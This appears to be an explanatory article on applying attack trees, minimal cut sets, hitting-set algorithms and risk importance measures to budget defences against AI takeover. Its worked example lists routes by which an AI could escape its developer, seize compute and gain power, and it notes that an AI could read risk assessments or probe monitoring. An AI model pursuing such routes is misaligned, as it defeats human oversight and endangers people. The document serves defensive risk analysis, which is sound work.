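# Minimal cut sets and defence budgets against AI takeover

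## Takeover plans as trees and the defender's choice

An AI takeover is a scenario in which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. None has happened, so anyone who wants to prevent one has to work from imagined plans. For example, an AI might copy itself out of the company that built it, or stay where it is and gather political influence. No government or AI developer can afford to guard equally well against all the many possible plans. The best way to spend the money depends on which steps all the plans share and which steps an attacker could swap for others.

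Safety engineers and computer-security specialists face the same kind of choice with reactors and computer networks, and they draw the ways things could go wrong as a tree. A takeover tree applies this method to an AI takeover, breaking it into sub-goals and then into single actions, until a defender can see what each defence would stop.

### Attack trees

The root of an attack tree, at the top, is the attacker's goal. The sub-goals that lead to it are below, and each can be divided into smaller sub-goals. The branches end in leaves, which are single actions that the analyst does not break down further. A gate connects each goal or sub-goal to the items directly below it. The attacker must achieve all of those items under an AND gate, but only one under an OR gate.

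The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who popularized the method, used a safe as his example in *Attack Trees* (1999). A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for someone to install it badly. These four options go under an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which needs an AND gate because the thief has to both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

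The analyst then gives each leaf a value, which can be as simple as "possible" or "impossible", and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker will pick that one, and an AND gate takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, the price of threatening the person instead.

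The idea came from reliability engineering. Fault trees, which have a system failure at the root and component failures at the leaves, date from the early 1960s, according to *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024). According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), their first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the move into security to Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994. The earliest use they found of the name "attack trees" is in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, although most people credit the name to Schneier. A patent that Schneier filed in December 1996 already lists allocating a security budget among the uses of such trees.

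Fault trees look like attack trees, but they describe components, such as pumps, that do not choose when to fail. Analysts of fault trees therefore combine the probabilities of all the ways a system could fail. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains that analysts of attack trees usually take the maximum instead, which is the probability of the attack most likely to succeed. This difference matters a good deal for a takeover, where the attacker may be a better planner than the defender.

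### The weakest link and the required stage

A well-known argument for pessimism about defence is that the defender has to close every route, because the attacker needs only one. Money spent defending one route is then wasted if another stays easy.

Schneier's own example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. He compared the longer key to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping that the enemy would run into it. His tree showed that key length hardly mattered, because an attacker could far more easily record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer.

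A dispute about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ends with a superintelligent AI killing most or all of humanity, has the same form. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubted the final step and judged the AI's success with the tools it would have (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) "far from a slam dunk". *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people could think of. If so, blocking every route that defenders have listed might not prevent a takeover.

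Both cases concern routes under an OR gate. The argument reverses under an AND gate, where the attacker has to complete every stage. Closing one stage that every plan has to pass through stops every plan, however many routes stay open elsewhere.

For example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) considers two ways of keeping an AI's goals safe: measures built into the "seed AI", the first system, which then improves itself, and measures taken during that self-improvement. If catastrophe requires both safeguards to fail (an AND gate), either one is enough to prevent it. If the failure of either one leads to catastrophe (an OR gate), both must work.

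Choosing the right gate matters a great deal, but the evidence does not always show which one is right. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) built attack trees from MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques that hackers have used in real campaigns. One small example has four techniques, including phishing emails with attachments and phishing emails with links. The first tree treats all four techniques as necessary, so a company could stop the whole campaign by blocking phishing links. The second tree puts the two kinds of phishing under an OR gate, so blocking links achieves nothing as long as attachments get through. The same record fits both trees, and the modeller has to choose between them. Likewise, anyone who says that an AI must complete some stage before it can take over is making a claim about the world that may be false.

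A required stage usually has its own OR gate, with several routes through it, and a defender who wants to close the stage has to close every route. The defender therefore faces the weakest-link problem again, on a smaller scale. Its severity depends on the stage's width, meaning the number of alternative routes through it, and on whether the defender has listed them all.

Nobody can be sure that a list of attacks is complete. Schneier advised writing down every attack one can think of, handing the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but he granted that one might still forget an attack. Jackson and colleagues are more worried about AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, and they consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended environments. Concentrating on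 one required stage helps a little, because the defender then needs a complete list of routes only for that stage.

### A takeover tree with numbers

To illustrate the defender's choice, suppose that a takeover requires three stages, joined by an AND gate at the root. The AI must escape its developer's control (A), secure computing power (B) and gain power that governments cannot resist (C). Each stage has an OR gate beneath it with two to four routes, and each route is a leaf. Published models divide takeover up differently. All the costs are invented for illustration.

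| Required stage | Route | Defender's cost to block | Attacker's cost to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: escape the developer's control | A1: the AI copies itself out | 4 | 10 |
| | A2: it runs unnoticed inside the company | 3 | 7 |
| | A3: people let it out | 2 | 4 |
| B: secure computing power | B1: it buys computing power | 6 | 5 |
| | B2: it seizes computing power | 5 | 8 |
| C: gain power governments cannot resist | C1: attack on infrastructure | 2 | 9 |
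| | C2: political manipulation | 3 | 6 |
| | C3: biological threat | 4 | 12 |
| | C4: armed machines | 6 | 15 |

The two columns use different units. The defender's costs are in money, while the attacker's figures stand for effort, time and the risk of discovery. The example also assumes, optimistically, that any defence the defender pays for works completely. According to the LessWrong reply to Buterin, the defensive technology in *AI 2027* would come from AIs allied with the attacker, and those AIs could fail to produce whatever would stop them.

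Written as a formula, the tree is short:

takeover = (A1 or A2 or A3) and (B1 or B2) and (C1 or C2 or C3 or C4)

Nicoletti and colleagues define an attack as any set of leaves. An attack succeeds if its leaves make the root true when one works up through the gates. A successful attack is minimal if no smaller set inside it would also succeed. Here, {A3, B1, C2} is a minimal attack because the AI gets out with people's help, buys computing power and manipulates politics, and the plan would fail if any of the three were left out. {A2, A3, B1, C2} also succeeds, but it is not minimal because A2 is unnecessary. Adding actions never makes a successful attack fail in this kind of tree, so a list of the minimal attacks is enough to describe all the successful ones.

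The takeover tree has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 minimal attacks. The cheapest is the one just described, at 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. The most expensive, which combines A1, B2 and C4, costs 33.

Nicoletti and colleagues treat minimal attacks with few steps as the main threats. Ranking by number of steps works well for their tree of how the hackers in Wocao, a real espionage campaign, first got into their targets' networks. The hackers could exploit either of two software flaws, or obtain valid login details and then connect through the company's remote-access system. That makes three minimal attacks, two with one step and one with two. In the takeover tree, all 24 minimal attacks have three steps, so counting steps doesn't rank them and the defender has to look at costs.

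A blocking set is the defender's counterpart to a minimal attack. Blocking every leaf in the set stops every attack, and leaving out any leaf would let at least one attack through. The set must therefore include at least one leaf from every minimal attack. In the Wocao example, the defender must fix both software flaws and either protect the login details or secure the remote-access system, so there are two blocking sets.

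The takeover tree has three:

- {A1, A2, A3}, at a cost of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9
- {B1, B2}, at a cost of 6 + 5 = 11
- {C1, C2, C3, C4}, at a cost of 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 15

The defender has to block every route in at least one stage, because an attacker with one open route in each stage can combine those routes into a complete plan. Blocking all nine leaves would cost 35, which is 26 more than closing stage A alone, and the extra spending would be unnecessary if the tree is right and the defences hold. Stage B has the fewest routes, but closing its two routes costs 11, while closing the three in A costs 9. In larger trees, where one action can serve several stages, finding the blocking sets takes an algorithm.

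The AND gate at the root doesn't specify the order of the stages. Some attack trees have a separate gate for steps that must happen in sequence, as *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) describes. Order affects how long an attack takes, because the times of sequential steps add up, while parallel steps take only as long as the slowest one. It doesn't change the blocking sets, because the attacker needs all three stages regardless of order.

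### Two meanings of "cut set"

Anyone who reads further will meet the term "minimal cut set", and it has two opposite meanings.

In books on fault trees, the term "cut set" belongs to the attacker's side. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest set of basic events that causes the top event if they all occur. In an attack tree the top event is the attacker's success, so a minimal cut set is a minimal attack. The handbook calls the defender's blocking set a "minimal path set", which is a smallest set of events such that the top event cannot happen if none of them occurs.

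In network theory, a cut is a set of links whose removal separates a starting point from a destination. If the network maps the attacker's routes, the defender can block them all by removing the links in a cut, and a minimal cut is a blocking set.

The word "cut" causes confusion because a cut is bad for an engineer who wants water to flow through a network, but good for a defender against takeover, who wants to block every route through a network of attacks. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes a system in which water reaches a reactor through a single valve and either of two pumps. The undesired event, that no water arrives, has two minimal cut sets: the valve fails closed, or both pumps fail. Each cuts off the water, so the word does have its network meaning. The minimal path sets, each of which keeps a path open, are the valve with the first pump and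 the valve with the second. The names "minimal attack" and "blocking set" avoid the confusion because the first clearly refers to the attacker's set and the second to the defender's.

The handbook also shows how to convert one kind of set into the other by swapping every AND gate for an OR gate and vice versa, and replacing each event with its opposite. For the takeover tree, this gives a tree of successful defence, in which the defender wins by blocking A1, A2 and A3, or B1 and B2, or all four routes through C.

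### Concentrating or spreading

Taken at face value, the example favours concentrating the defence on one stage. A defender with 9 units can close stage A and stop all 24 attacks, whereas spreading the same units across the tree would stop only some of them.

But a defender with 8 units cannot close any stage. It could still spend 7 on blocking A3, C1 and C2. The cheapest remaining attack would then be A2, B1 and C3, which costs 24 instead of 15. The added cost might be enough to delay an AI or get it caught.

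The defender with 9 units also needs the list of routes to be complete. Suppose the AI has a fourth way out of the developer's control that nobody thought of and that costs it only 4. The defender who closed A1, A2 and A3 has gained nothing, because the cheapest attack costs 15 again. The defender who spent 7 on A3, C1 and C2 is also worse off than before, but the cheapest attack still costs 21. Should the defender then spend the money on closing a required stage or spread it over the routes?

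## Finding the sets of defences that block every route

A defender who is thinking of closing a whole stage has to know which sets of leaves would do it and what each set costs. In the example this takes no work, because each bracket of the formula is one of the three blocking sets:

takeover = (A1 or A2 or A3) and (B1 or B2) and (C1 or C2 or C3 or C4)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the 24 minimal attacks. The number of attacks is the product of the number of routes at each stage, while the number of blocking sets equals the number of stages. A fourth required stage with five routes would raise the number of attacks from 24 to 120 but add only one blocking set.

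Most real trees also have AND gates below the OR gates. Suppose buying computing power (B1) required both money and a false identity. The defender could then close stage B by blocking B2 and either the money or the false identity, so the tree would have four blocking sets. With a few more such layers, nobody can find the blocking sets just by looking at the tree.

An analyst also has to decide what to minimize. Closing stage B requires blocking the fewest leaves, while closing stage A costs the least. Stage B would be the better choice on both measures if the cost of blocking B1 fell from 6 to below 4.

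### Expanding the tree from the top

The classic algorithm for listing minimal attacks is MOCUS, short for "method for obtaining cut sets". Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, credits it to Fussell and Vesely in 1972 and calls it the core of many fault-tree programs. The algorithm starts with a single row containing only the root, then repeatedly replaces gates with the items below them until only leaves remain. Olmos and Wolf (1977), in *A Modular Approach to Fault Tree and Reliability Analysis*, explain that replacing an AND gate makes a row longer and replacing an OR gate adds rows. This is because the attacker needs every item under an AND gate, while each item under an OR gate starts a separate attack.

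For the takeover tree, the expansion goes as follows:

| Gate replaced | Number of rows | First row |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | takeover |
| Root (AND) | 1 | A, B, C |
| Stage A (OR) | 3 | A1, B, C |
| Stage B (OR) | 6 | A1, B1, C |
| Stage C (OR) | 24 | A1, B1, C1 |

The last step of the algorithm deletes repeated leaves within each row, then discards any row that contains every leaf of another row (absorption). This changes nothing here because each leaf appears only once in the tree.

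Lists of this kind get long quickly. Olmos and Wolf describe a protective circuit in a nuclear reactor whose fault tree has 29 events and 19 gates. The tree has 100 minimal cut sets (the engineers' name for minimal attacks): 8 single events, 12 pairs and 80 triples. Of these, 84 differ only in which of six interchangeable components has failed. Olmos and Wolf treated those six as one component, called a module, which reduced the 84 sets to 14. When they applied the same idea to a reactor's injection system, their program ran 25 times as fast as MOCUS. Each stage of the takeover tree is also a module, so a defender can treat stage A as a single item that costs 9 to block.

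Engineers with a very large tree often list only the sets of up to three events. This is reasonable for pumps and valves, because four independent parts seldom fail at once. It is much riskier against an attacker who can plan a ten-step operation. Another of Olmos and Wolf's trees has nine events and four minimal cut sets, and the two shortest are {3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. An analyst who kept only the first would conclude that preventing any one of events 3, 6 and 7 was enough. Preventing 6 or 7 would block all four sets, but preventing 3 would block only the first.

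### When one action serves two stages

So far each leaf has belonged to one stage. But an AI that talks people into letting it out (A3) might win political influence (C2) by the same act of persuasion. Call this single leaf P, and suppose that it costs as much as the dearer of the two leaves it replaces, which is 3 to block and 6 to use. The formula becomes:

takeover = (A1 or A2 or P) and (B1 or B2) and (C1 or P or C3 or C4)

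MOCUS again produces 24 rows, but this time not all of them are minimal. Two rows contain P twice and shrink to {P, B1} and {P, B2}. Another ten contain P once, along with a leaf the attacker no longer needs, so the algorithm discards them. For example, it discards {A1, B1, P} because that row contains {P, B1}. The 12 rows without P stay, which leaves 14 minimal attacks. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, works through a similar case, where nine combinations shrink to seven because one event appears in two places.

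The defender is no safer even though there are fewer attacks, because the cheapest attack used to cost 15 and {P, B1} now costs only 11.

The tree still has three blocking sets: {A1, A2, P}, {B1, B2} and {C1, P, C3, C4}. They cost 10, 11 and 15 respectively. P is in two of them, but blocking P alone doesn't stop the AI at either stage, because it can still copy itself out and attack infrastructure.

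### Blocking sets as hitting sets

A blocking set contains at least one leaf from every minimal attack, so mathematicians call it a hitting set. Finding the smallest or cheapest one is the minimum hitting set problem.

Conversely, every minimal attack contains at least one leaf from every blocking set, as {A3, B1, C2} does in the original tree. Because of this symmetry, called duality, any program that finds minimal attacks can also find blocking sets if the analyst first swaps the AND and OR gates, as Olmos and Wolf did with MOCUS. On the swapped takeover tree, MOCUS produces three rows, one for each stage, without listing the 24 attacks.

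Security researchers encountered the same problem in attack graphs. Tang (2008), in *Complex Attack Analysis and Safeguard Selection*, describes each node as a snapshot of a network's security. Each link is a step that changes the network's state, and a full attack is a path from the starting state to the attacker's goal. One action can appear on many links, so preventing it may cut many paths at once. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, proved that choosing a minimal set of security measures for such a network is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other.

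No known method is fast in every case, so Jha and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm, which makes the best-looking choice at each step. They proved limits on how far its answer can be from the best one. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing also use textbook algorithms that give approximate answers.

A greedy algorithm can waste money even on a small tree. Suppose it always buys the leaf that stops the most remaining attacks per unit spent. In the tree with P, two leaves tie for first place, because A2 stops six attacks for 3 units and C1 stops four for 2 units. If the algorithm starts with A2, it then buys A1 and P, which completes the cheapest blocking set at 10 units. If it starts with C1, it still buys A2, A1 and P, so it spends 12 units, including 2 on C1, which was unnecessary.

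Tang's thesis uses integer programming to find the cheapest set of defences exactly, a problem often called minimum-cost hardening. For the takeover tree, the program would have nine variables, one for each leaf, set to 1 if the defender blocks the leaf and 0 if not. It would minimize the total price of the blocked leaves under 24 conditions, one for each minimal attack. Each condition would require the defender to block at least one of that attack's three leaves. Tang's prototype handled simulated networks with thousands of hosts, although its speed depended heavily on how much detail the model included.

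The thesis also assumes that an attacker never loses anything it has gained. This matters for takeover because, in reality, an AI that had bought computing power might lose it when somebody noticed. Tang argues that the assumption is safe because it describes the worst case. The analysis may include attacks that would fail in practice, so the defender may pay for more than is necessary, but the assumption will not cause the analysis to miss an attack that would work.

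### Easy cases and hard ones

If no leaf appears twice, we can easily find the cheapest blocking set by working up from the leaves. An OR gate gets the sum of the prices directly below it, and an AND gate gets the lowest price directly below it. These are the attacker's rules with the gates exchanged. The root of the takeover tree therefore gets 9, the price of stage A. The calculation visits each gate once, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the time.

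*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga) seems to contradict this, because it lists "the cost to defend against all attacks" among the quantities that a bottom-up calculation cannot find. But its formula adds up the price of the cheapest leaf in each attack, so it counts the same defence repeatedly. For the takeover tree, it would give 64, when the right figure is 9. A defender who blocks A3 pays for it only once, even though A3 appears in eight attacks.

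A bottom-up calculation can count shared leaves twice. In the tree with P, the attacker's cheapest routes through the three stages cost 6, 5 and 6, which add up to 17. The cheapest attack actually costs 11, because the attacker has to perform P only once. The defender's total of 10 is correct because no blocking set in this tree needs P in two places, but in other trees the defender's calculation would also count shared leaves twice.

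Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves can be shared, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the tree grows. By duality, finding a smallest blocking set is just as hard. This also follows directly from the hitting set problem, because any such problem can be drawn as a tree with an AND gate for each set on its list and an OR gate at the root joining them. The smallest blocking set of that tree is the smallest hitting set, so a fast method for all trees would solve every hitting set problem quickly.

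Plain networks are an exception. If the attacker only has to get from a start to a goal along some chain of links, and each link has its own price, the cheapest cut is easy to find even in a very large network. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the price of that cut equals the largest flow the network could carry if each link were a pipe with its price as its capacity. The original takeover tree can be redrawn as such a network. Three pipes lead out of the developer's control, two lead from there to computing power, and four lead on to takeover. The three pipes in stage A can carry at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 units, so the whole network can carry no more than that, however wide the later pipes are.

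The method fails when a step needs two things at once, because it treats either one as enough. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about graphs that mix AND and OR gates, for which finding the minimum-weight cut is NP-complete (roughly speaking, as hard as the hitting set problem).

These results are about the worst case. Two kinds of program often solve large trees with shared leaves quickly all the same.

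### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions. Each node stands for one leaf and has two exits, "yes" if the attacker uses that leaf and "no" if not. Every path ends at either 1, for takeover, or 0, for failure. Each leaf appears at most once on any path, which removes the double counting.

The tree with P needs only eight nodes if the questions come in the order B1, B2, P, A1, A2, C1, C3, C4:

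| Node | If yes, go to | If no, go to |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | P | B2 |
| B2 | P | 0 |
| P | 1 | A1 |
| A1 | C1 | A2 |
| A2 | C1 | 0 |
| C1 | 1 | C3 |
| C3 | 1 | C4 |
| C4 | 1 | 0 |

The cheapest attack is given by the cheapest path to 1 when each "yes" is charged at the attacker's cost. That path takes "yes" at B1 and P, and it costs 5 + 6 = 11. The cheapest blocking set is given by the cheapest path to 0 when each "no" is charged at the defender's cost. That path takes "yes" at B1 and "no" at P, A1 and A2, and it costs 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

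The algorithm by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues visits each node of the diagram once, so it is fast as long as the diagram is small. Its size depends on the order of the questions. If P comes first, followed by stages A, B and C, the diagram for the same tree has ten nodes instead of eight, because the questions about stage B appear twice. In the worst case, the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but rules of thumb usually find one that is good enough. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also save time by separately analysing any part of the tree that shares no leaves with the rest, such as stage B.

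### MaxSAT solvers

A MaxSAT solver is a general-purpose program that takes a list of logical conditions, some of which it must satisfy and some of which it may break for a penalty. It looks for the solution with the smallest total penalty. For the takeover tree, the required condition is that takeover fails. Each leaf also has a condition that it stays unblocked, which the solver may break for a penalty equal to the price of blocking that leaf. In the original tree, the solver would block A1, A2 and A3, for a total penalty of 9.

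Barrère and colleagues used this method to find the weak points of industrial plants. Their attacker is a saboteur who wants to stop a plant from working, as a defender wants to stop a takeover, so the saboteur's cheapest plan corresponds to a cheapest blocking set. In one example, an actuator depends on a controller, which needs a second program and a reading from either of two sensors. Disabling the controller costs the saboteur 10, disabling the second program costs 5, and disabling both sensors costs 4. The cheapest plan therefore has two targets while the others have one each, just as closing stage A takes more leaves than closing stage B.

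The solver needs the formula in a standard form, as a list of conditions that must all hold. Multiplying the formula out to reach this form can make it grow exponentially, which Barrère and colleagues say limits the direct approach to a few hundred nodes. They instead used the Tseitin transformation, which adds variables to keep the formula short. On a 2014 laptop, their program took about 3 seconds on average for random graphs with 10,000 nodes, and about 15 seconds for 20,000.

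In a benchmark later that year, *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019*, the same group solved 80 random graphs of between 5,000 and 20,000 nodes in 0.8 to 8.4 seconds each. Times varied even among graphs of the same size, with ten graphs of 15,000 nodes and the same mix of gates taking from 0.9 to 8.4 seconds.

The method can also search for the attacker's best plan. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Barrère and Hankin (2020) look for the most probable minimal cut set of a fault tree. The solver adds penalties, but probabilities multiply, so Barrère and Hankin use logarithms to turn the products into sums. Their example is a fire protection system that fails if both of its sensors fail, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. It also fails if there is no water, which has a probability of 0.001. The pair of sensors is the most probable cut set, at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, even though a lack of water is enough by itself. In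 a second benchmark, *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*, they solved 80 random fault trees of 2,500 to 10,000 nodes, with shared leaves, in 0.2 to 2.3 seconds each. An analyst would have to swap the AND and OR gates before using this program to find blocking sets.

Random graphs may be easier or harder to solve than trees that people draw. But a takeover tree that experts could check by hand would have perhaps a few hundred leaves, far fewer than the graphs in these tests, so computing time is unlikely to limit a defender. Errors in the tree are a bigger worry, because the solver will then give an exact answer to the wrong problem.

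### What one wrong gate does

Suppose that the analyst is wrong about the root of the original tree, and that any one of the three stages is enough for takeover. The formula becomes:

takeover = (A1 or A2 or A3) or (B1 or B2) or (C1 or C2 or C3 or C4)

Each leaf is now a complete attack, so there are nine minimal attacks instead of 24. The only blocking set contains all nine leaves and costs 35. A defender who trusted the old tree and spent 9 on stage A has raised the cost of the cheapest attack only from 4 (A3) to 5 (B1).

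A mistake lower down can be just as bad. If the analyst thinks the AI needs all four routes through stage C, when any one would do, the solver will recommend blocking C1 alone, for 2 units instead of 9. This achieves nothing, because the cheapest attack uses C2 and still costs 15.

Published models of AI takeover differ in some of their gates, so analysts will often be unsure whether to draw an AND or an OR gate. They can solve the tree both ways, which takes seconds, or more cautiously draw an OR gate wherever they are in doubt. Any attack that succeeds under an AND gate also succeeds under an OR gate, so defences that stop every attack in the OR version also stop every attack in the AND version. In the example, this caution adds 7 units to the defence budget if the doubt is about stage C and 26 if it is about the root.

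## Ranking single defences by the risk each removes

A blocking set would stop every attack if each defence in it worked perfectly. Most real defences only lower the attacker's chance of success at one step, and a defender may have the budget for just one or two of them. Reliability engineers compare such improvements using importance measures, which show how much a system's total risk changes when one part of it changes.

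### Four importance measures

In the formulas, F is the probability of takeover. F(1) is that probability if the attacker were certain to complete a given step, and F(0) is the probability if the attacker could not complete it. F(i) is the probability calculated from only the minimal attacks that include the step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed SAPHIRE, a risk-analysis program that calculates all four measures below. The definitions follow the NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (2011), which calls the last two the risk increase ratio and the risk reduction ratio.

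| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | F(1) − F(0) | How strongly the total risk responds to a change at this step |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | F(i) / F | Share of the risk that comes from attacks using this step |
| Risk achievement worth | F(1) / F | Factor by which the risk rises if the defence here fails completely |
| Risk reduction worth | F / F(0) | Factor by which the risk falls if the defence here becomes perfect |

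*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines risk reduction worth to help engineers choose what to improve, and risk achievement worth to help them choose what to maintain most carefully. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) gives much the same ranking as risk reduction worth, which equals 1/(1 − FV) according to *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014).

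Barrère and Hankin's fire protection system shows why an engineer might want more than one measure of a component's importance. Suppose it can fail in only two ways: both sensors fail (probability 0.02) or there is no water (0.001). The sensors account for about 95% of the risk, so improving them could reduce it the most. But losing the water supply would multiply the risk by about 48, while losing one sensor would multiply it by 5 or 10, depending on which. The water supply therefore needs the most careful maintenance.

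Nuclear analysts use the measures to sort a plant's equipment into categories, then decide how much special treatment each category needs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, describes one scheme. A part is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2. It also qualifies if its Fussell-Vesely importance alone is above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth alone is above 100. An expert panel makes the final decision, using other information about the plant. Inspection guidance from the NRC (2026) still refers to programmes under 10 CFR 50.69, the rule that allows operators to categorize equipment by risk.

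The committee considered the choice of importance measures somewhat arbitrary and warned that a group of parts can matter even when no single part in it does. Some operators had replaced importance measures with "success paths", which correspond to blocking sets. The committee agreed that this approach might have advantages for defence in depth.

### Three required stages

Suppose the attacker has a 0.5 chance of passing stage A of the takeover tree, 0.2 for stage B and 0.8 for stage C, and the three outcomes are independent. The probability of takeover is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. That probability would rise to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the attacker were certain to pass stage B, and fall to 0 if stage B were closed. The Birnbaum importance of B is the difference between these two values, 0.4, and its risk achievement worth is 0.4/0.08 = 5.

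| Stage | Attacker's chance | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 | Infinite |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | Infinite |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1 | Infinite |

Neither Fussell-Vesely importance nor risk reduction worth can rank required stages, because every successful attack goes through all of them and closing any one removes all the risk. The nuclear thresholds would put all three stages in the top category.

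The other two measures rank stage B first, although its defences are already the strongest. Taking ten percentage points off the attacker's chance at B would halve the probability of takeover to 0.04. The same reduction would lower it only to 0.064 at A or 0.07 at C.

But cutting the attacker's chance by ten points may cost far more at B, where it would halve that chance, than at C, where it would reduce it by an eighth. If the same money could halve the attacker's chance at any stage, the probability of takeover would fall to 0.04 whichever stage the defender chose. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), which applies importance measures to equipment vendors and cloud platforms, suggests combining Birnbaum importance with the part's own risk. Multiplying the two gives 0.08 for every stage here, so the stages tie. The defender needs to know what each improvement costs before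 choosing where to spend.

Risk achievement worth is still useful for maintenance. If the defences at stage B lapsed, the probability of takeover would rise from 8% to 40%, whereas a lapse at stage C would raise it only to 10%.

### When the attacker chooses

An attacker, unlike a pump, can change its plan in response to a defence. Suppose the attacker can try only one route through stage A, and its chance of success is 0.5 if people let it out (A3), 0.4 if it runs unnoticed inside the company (A2) and 0.2 if it copies itself out (A1). It picks A3, so its chance of getting through stage A is the 0.5 used above.

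| Routes the defender blocks | Attacker's best remaining chance at A | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| A1 or A2, or both | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| A2 and A3 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Blocking A3 alone would cut the risk by only a fifth, because the attacker would switch to A2. An analyst who treated the attacker's choice as fixed would give A3 a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and expect blocking it to remove all the risk. Blocking A2 alone would not reduce the risk, but blocking it after A3 would halve the remaining risk, which is an extreme example of the committee's warning about groups.

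The defender may also fail to predict the attacker's choice, because the attacker can learn more before acting. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides initially give one attack a 30% chance of success and the other 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both.

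A conventional analysis predicts the 60% attack and recommends defending only against that. This is right if the attacker's research could change the estimates only slightly, because the attacker would then never switch. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the 60% attack would work, there is a 40% chance that it learns the attack would fail and switches to another. Against such an attacker, splitting the defence would save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating it on the 60% attack.

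The ranking can also influence the attacker. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks, avoids the top two because they may be well defended and the bottom two because they may not work, and chooses the middle one. The attacks the defender thought most likely then have no chance of happening. This is a practical concern with AI, since a system working inside its developer's network might be able to read the company's risk assessments or test its monitoring.

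In a reply to a defender of the conventional method, Brown and Cox argue that analysts who put themselves in the attacker's place may get results that are worse than useless when the attacker knows things they do not. They recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case. Game-theoretic models go further and solve for the attacker's choice together with the defender's.

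### A bowtie model of losing control over AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed fault trees and other classical methods that analysts could adapt to AI, and found existing work fragmented. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026) assigns numbers to a whole diagram to estimate the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070.

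The study uses a bowtie diagram, with loss of control in the middle, six threats that could cause it on the left and six possible consequences on the right. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers, and all of them must fail for that threat to cause a loss of control. The probability that a threat causes a loss of control is its starting probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers. The table gives the study's central estimates.

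| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their chance of failure | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself recursively | 15% | Containment 60%, computing controls 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, computing controls 40% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
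| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off-switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare kill switches 60%, computing controls 40% | 2.2% |
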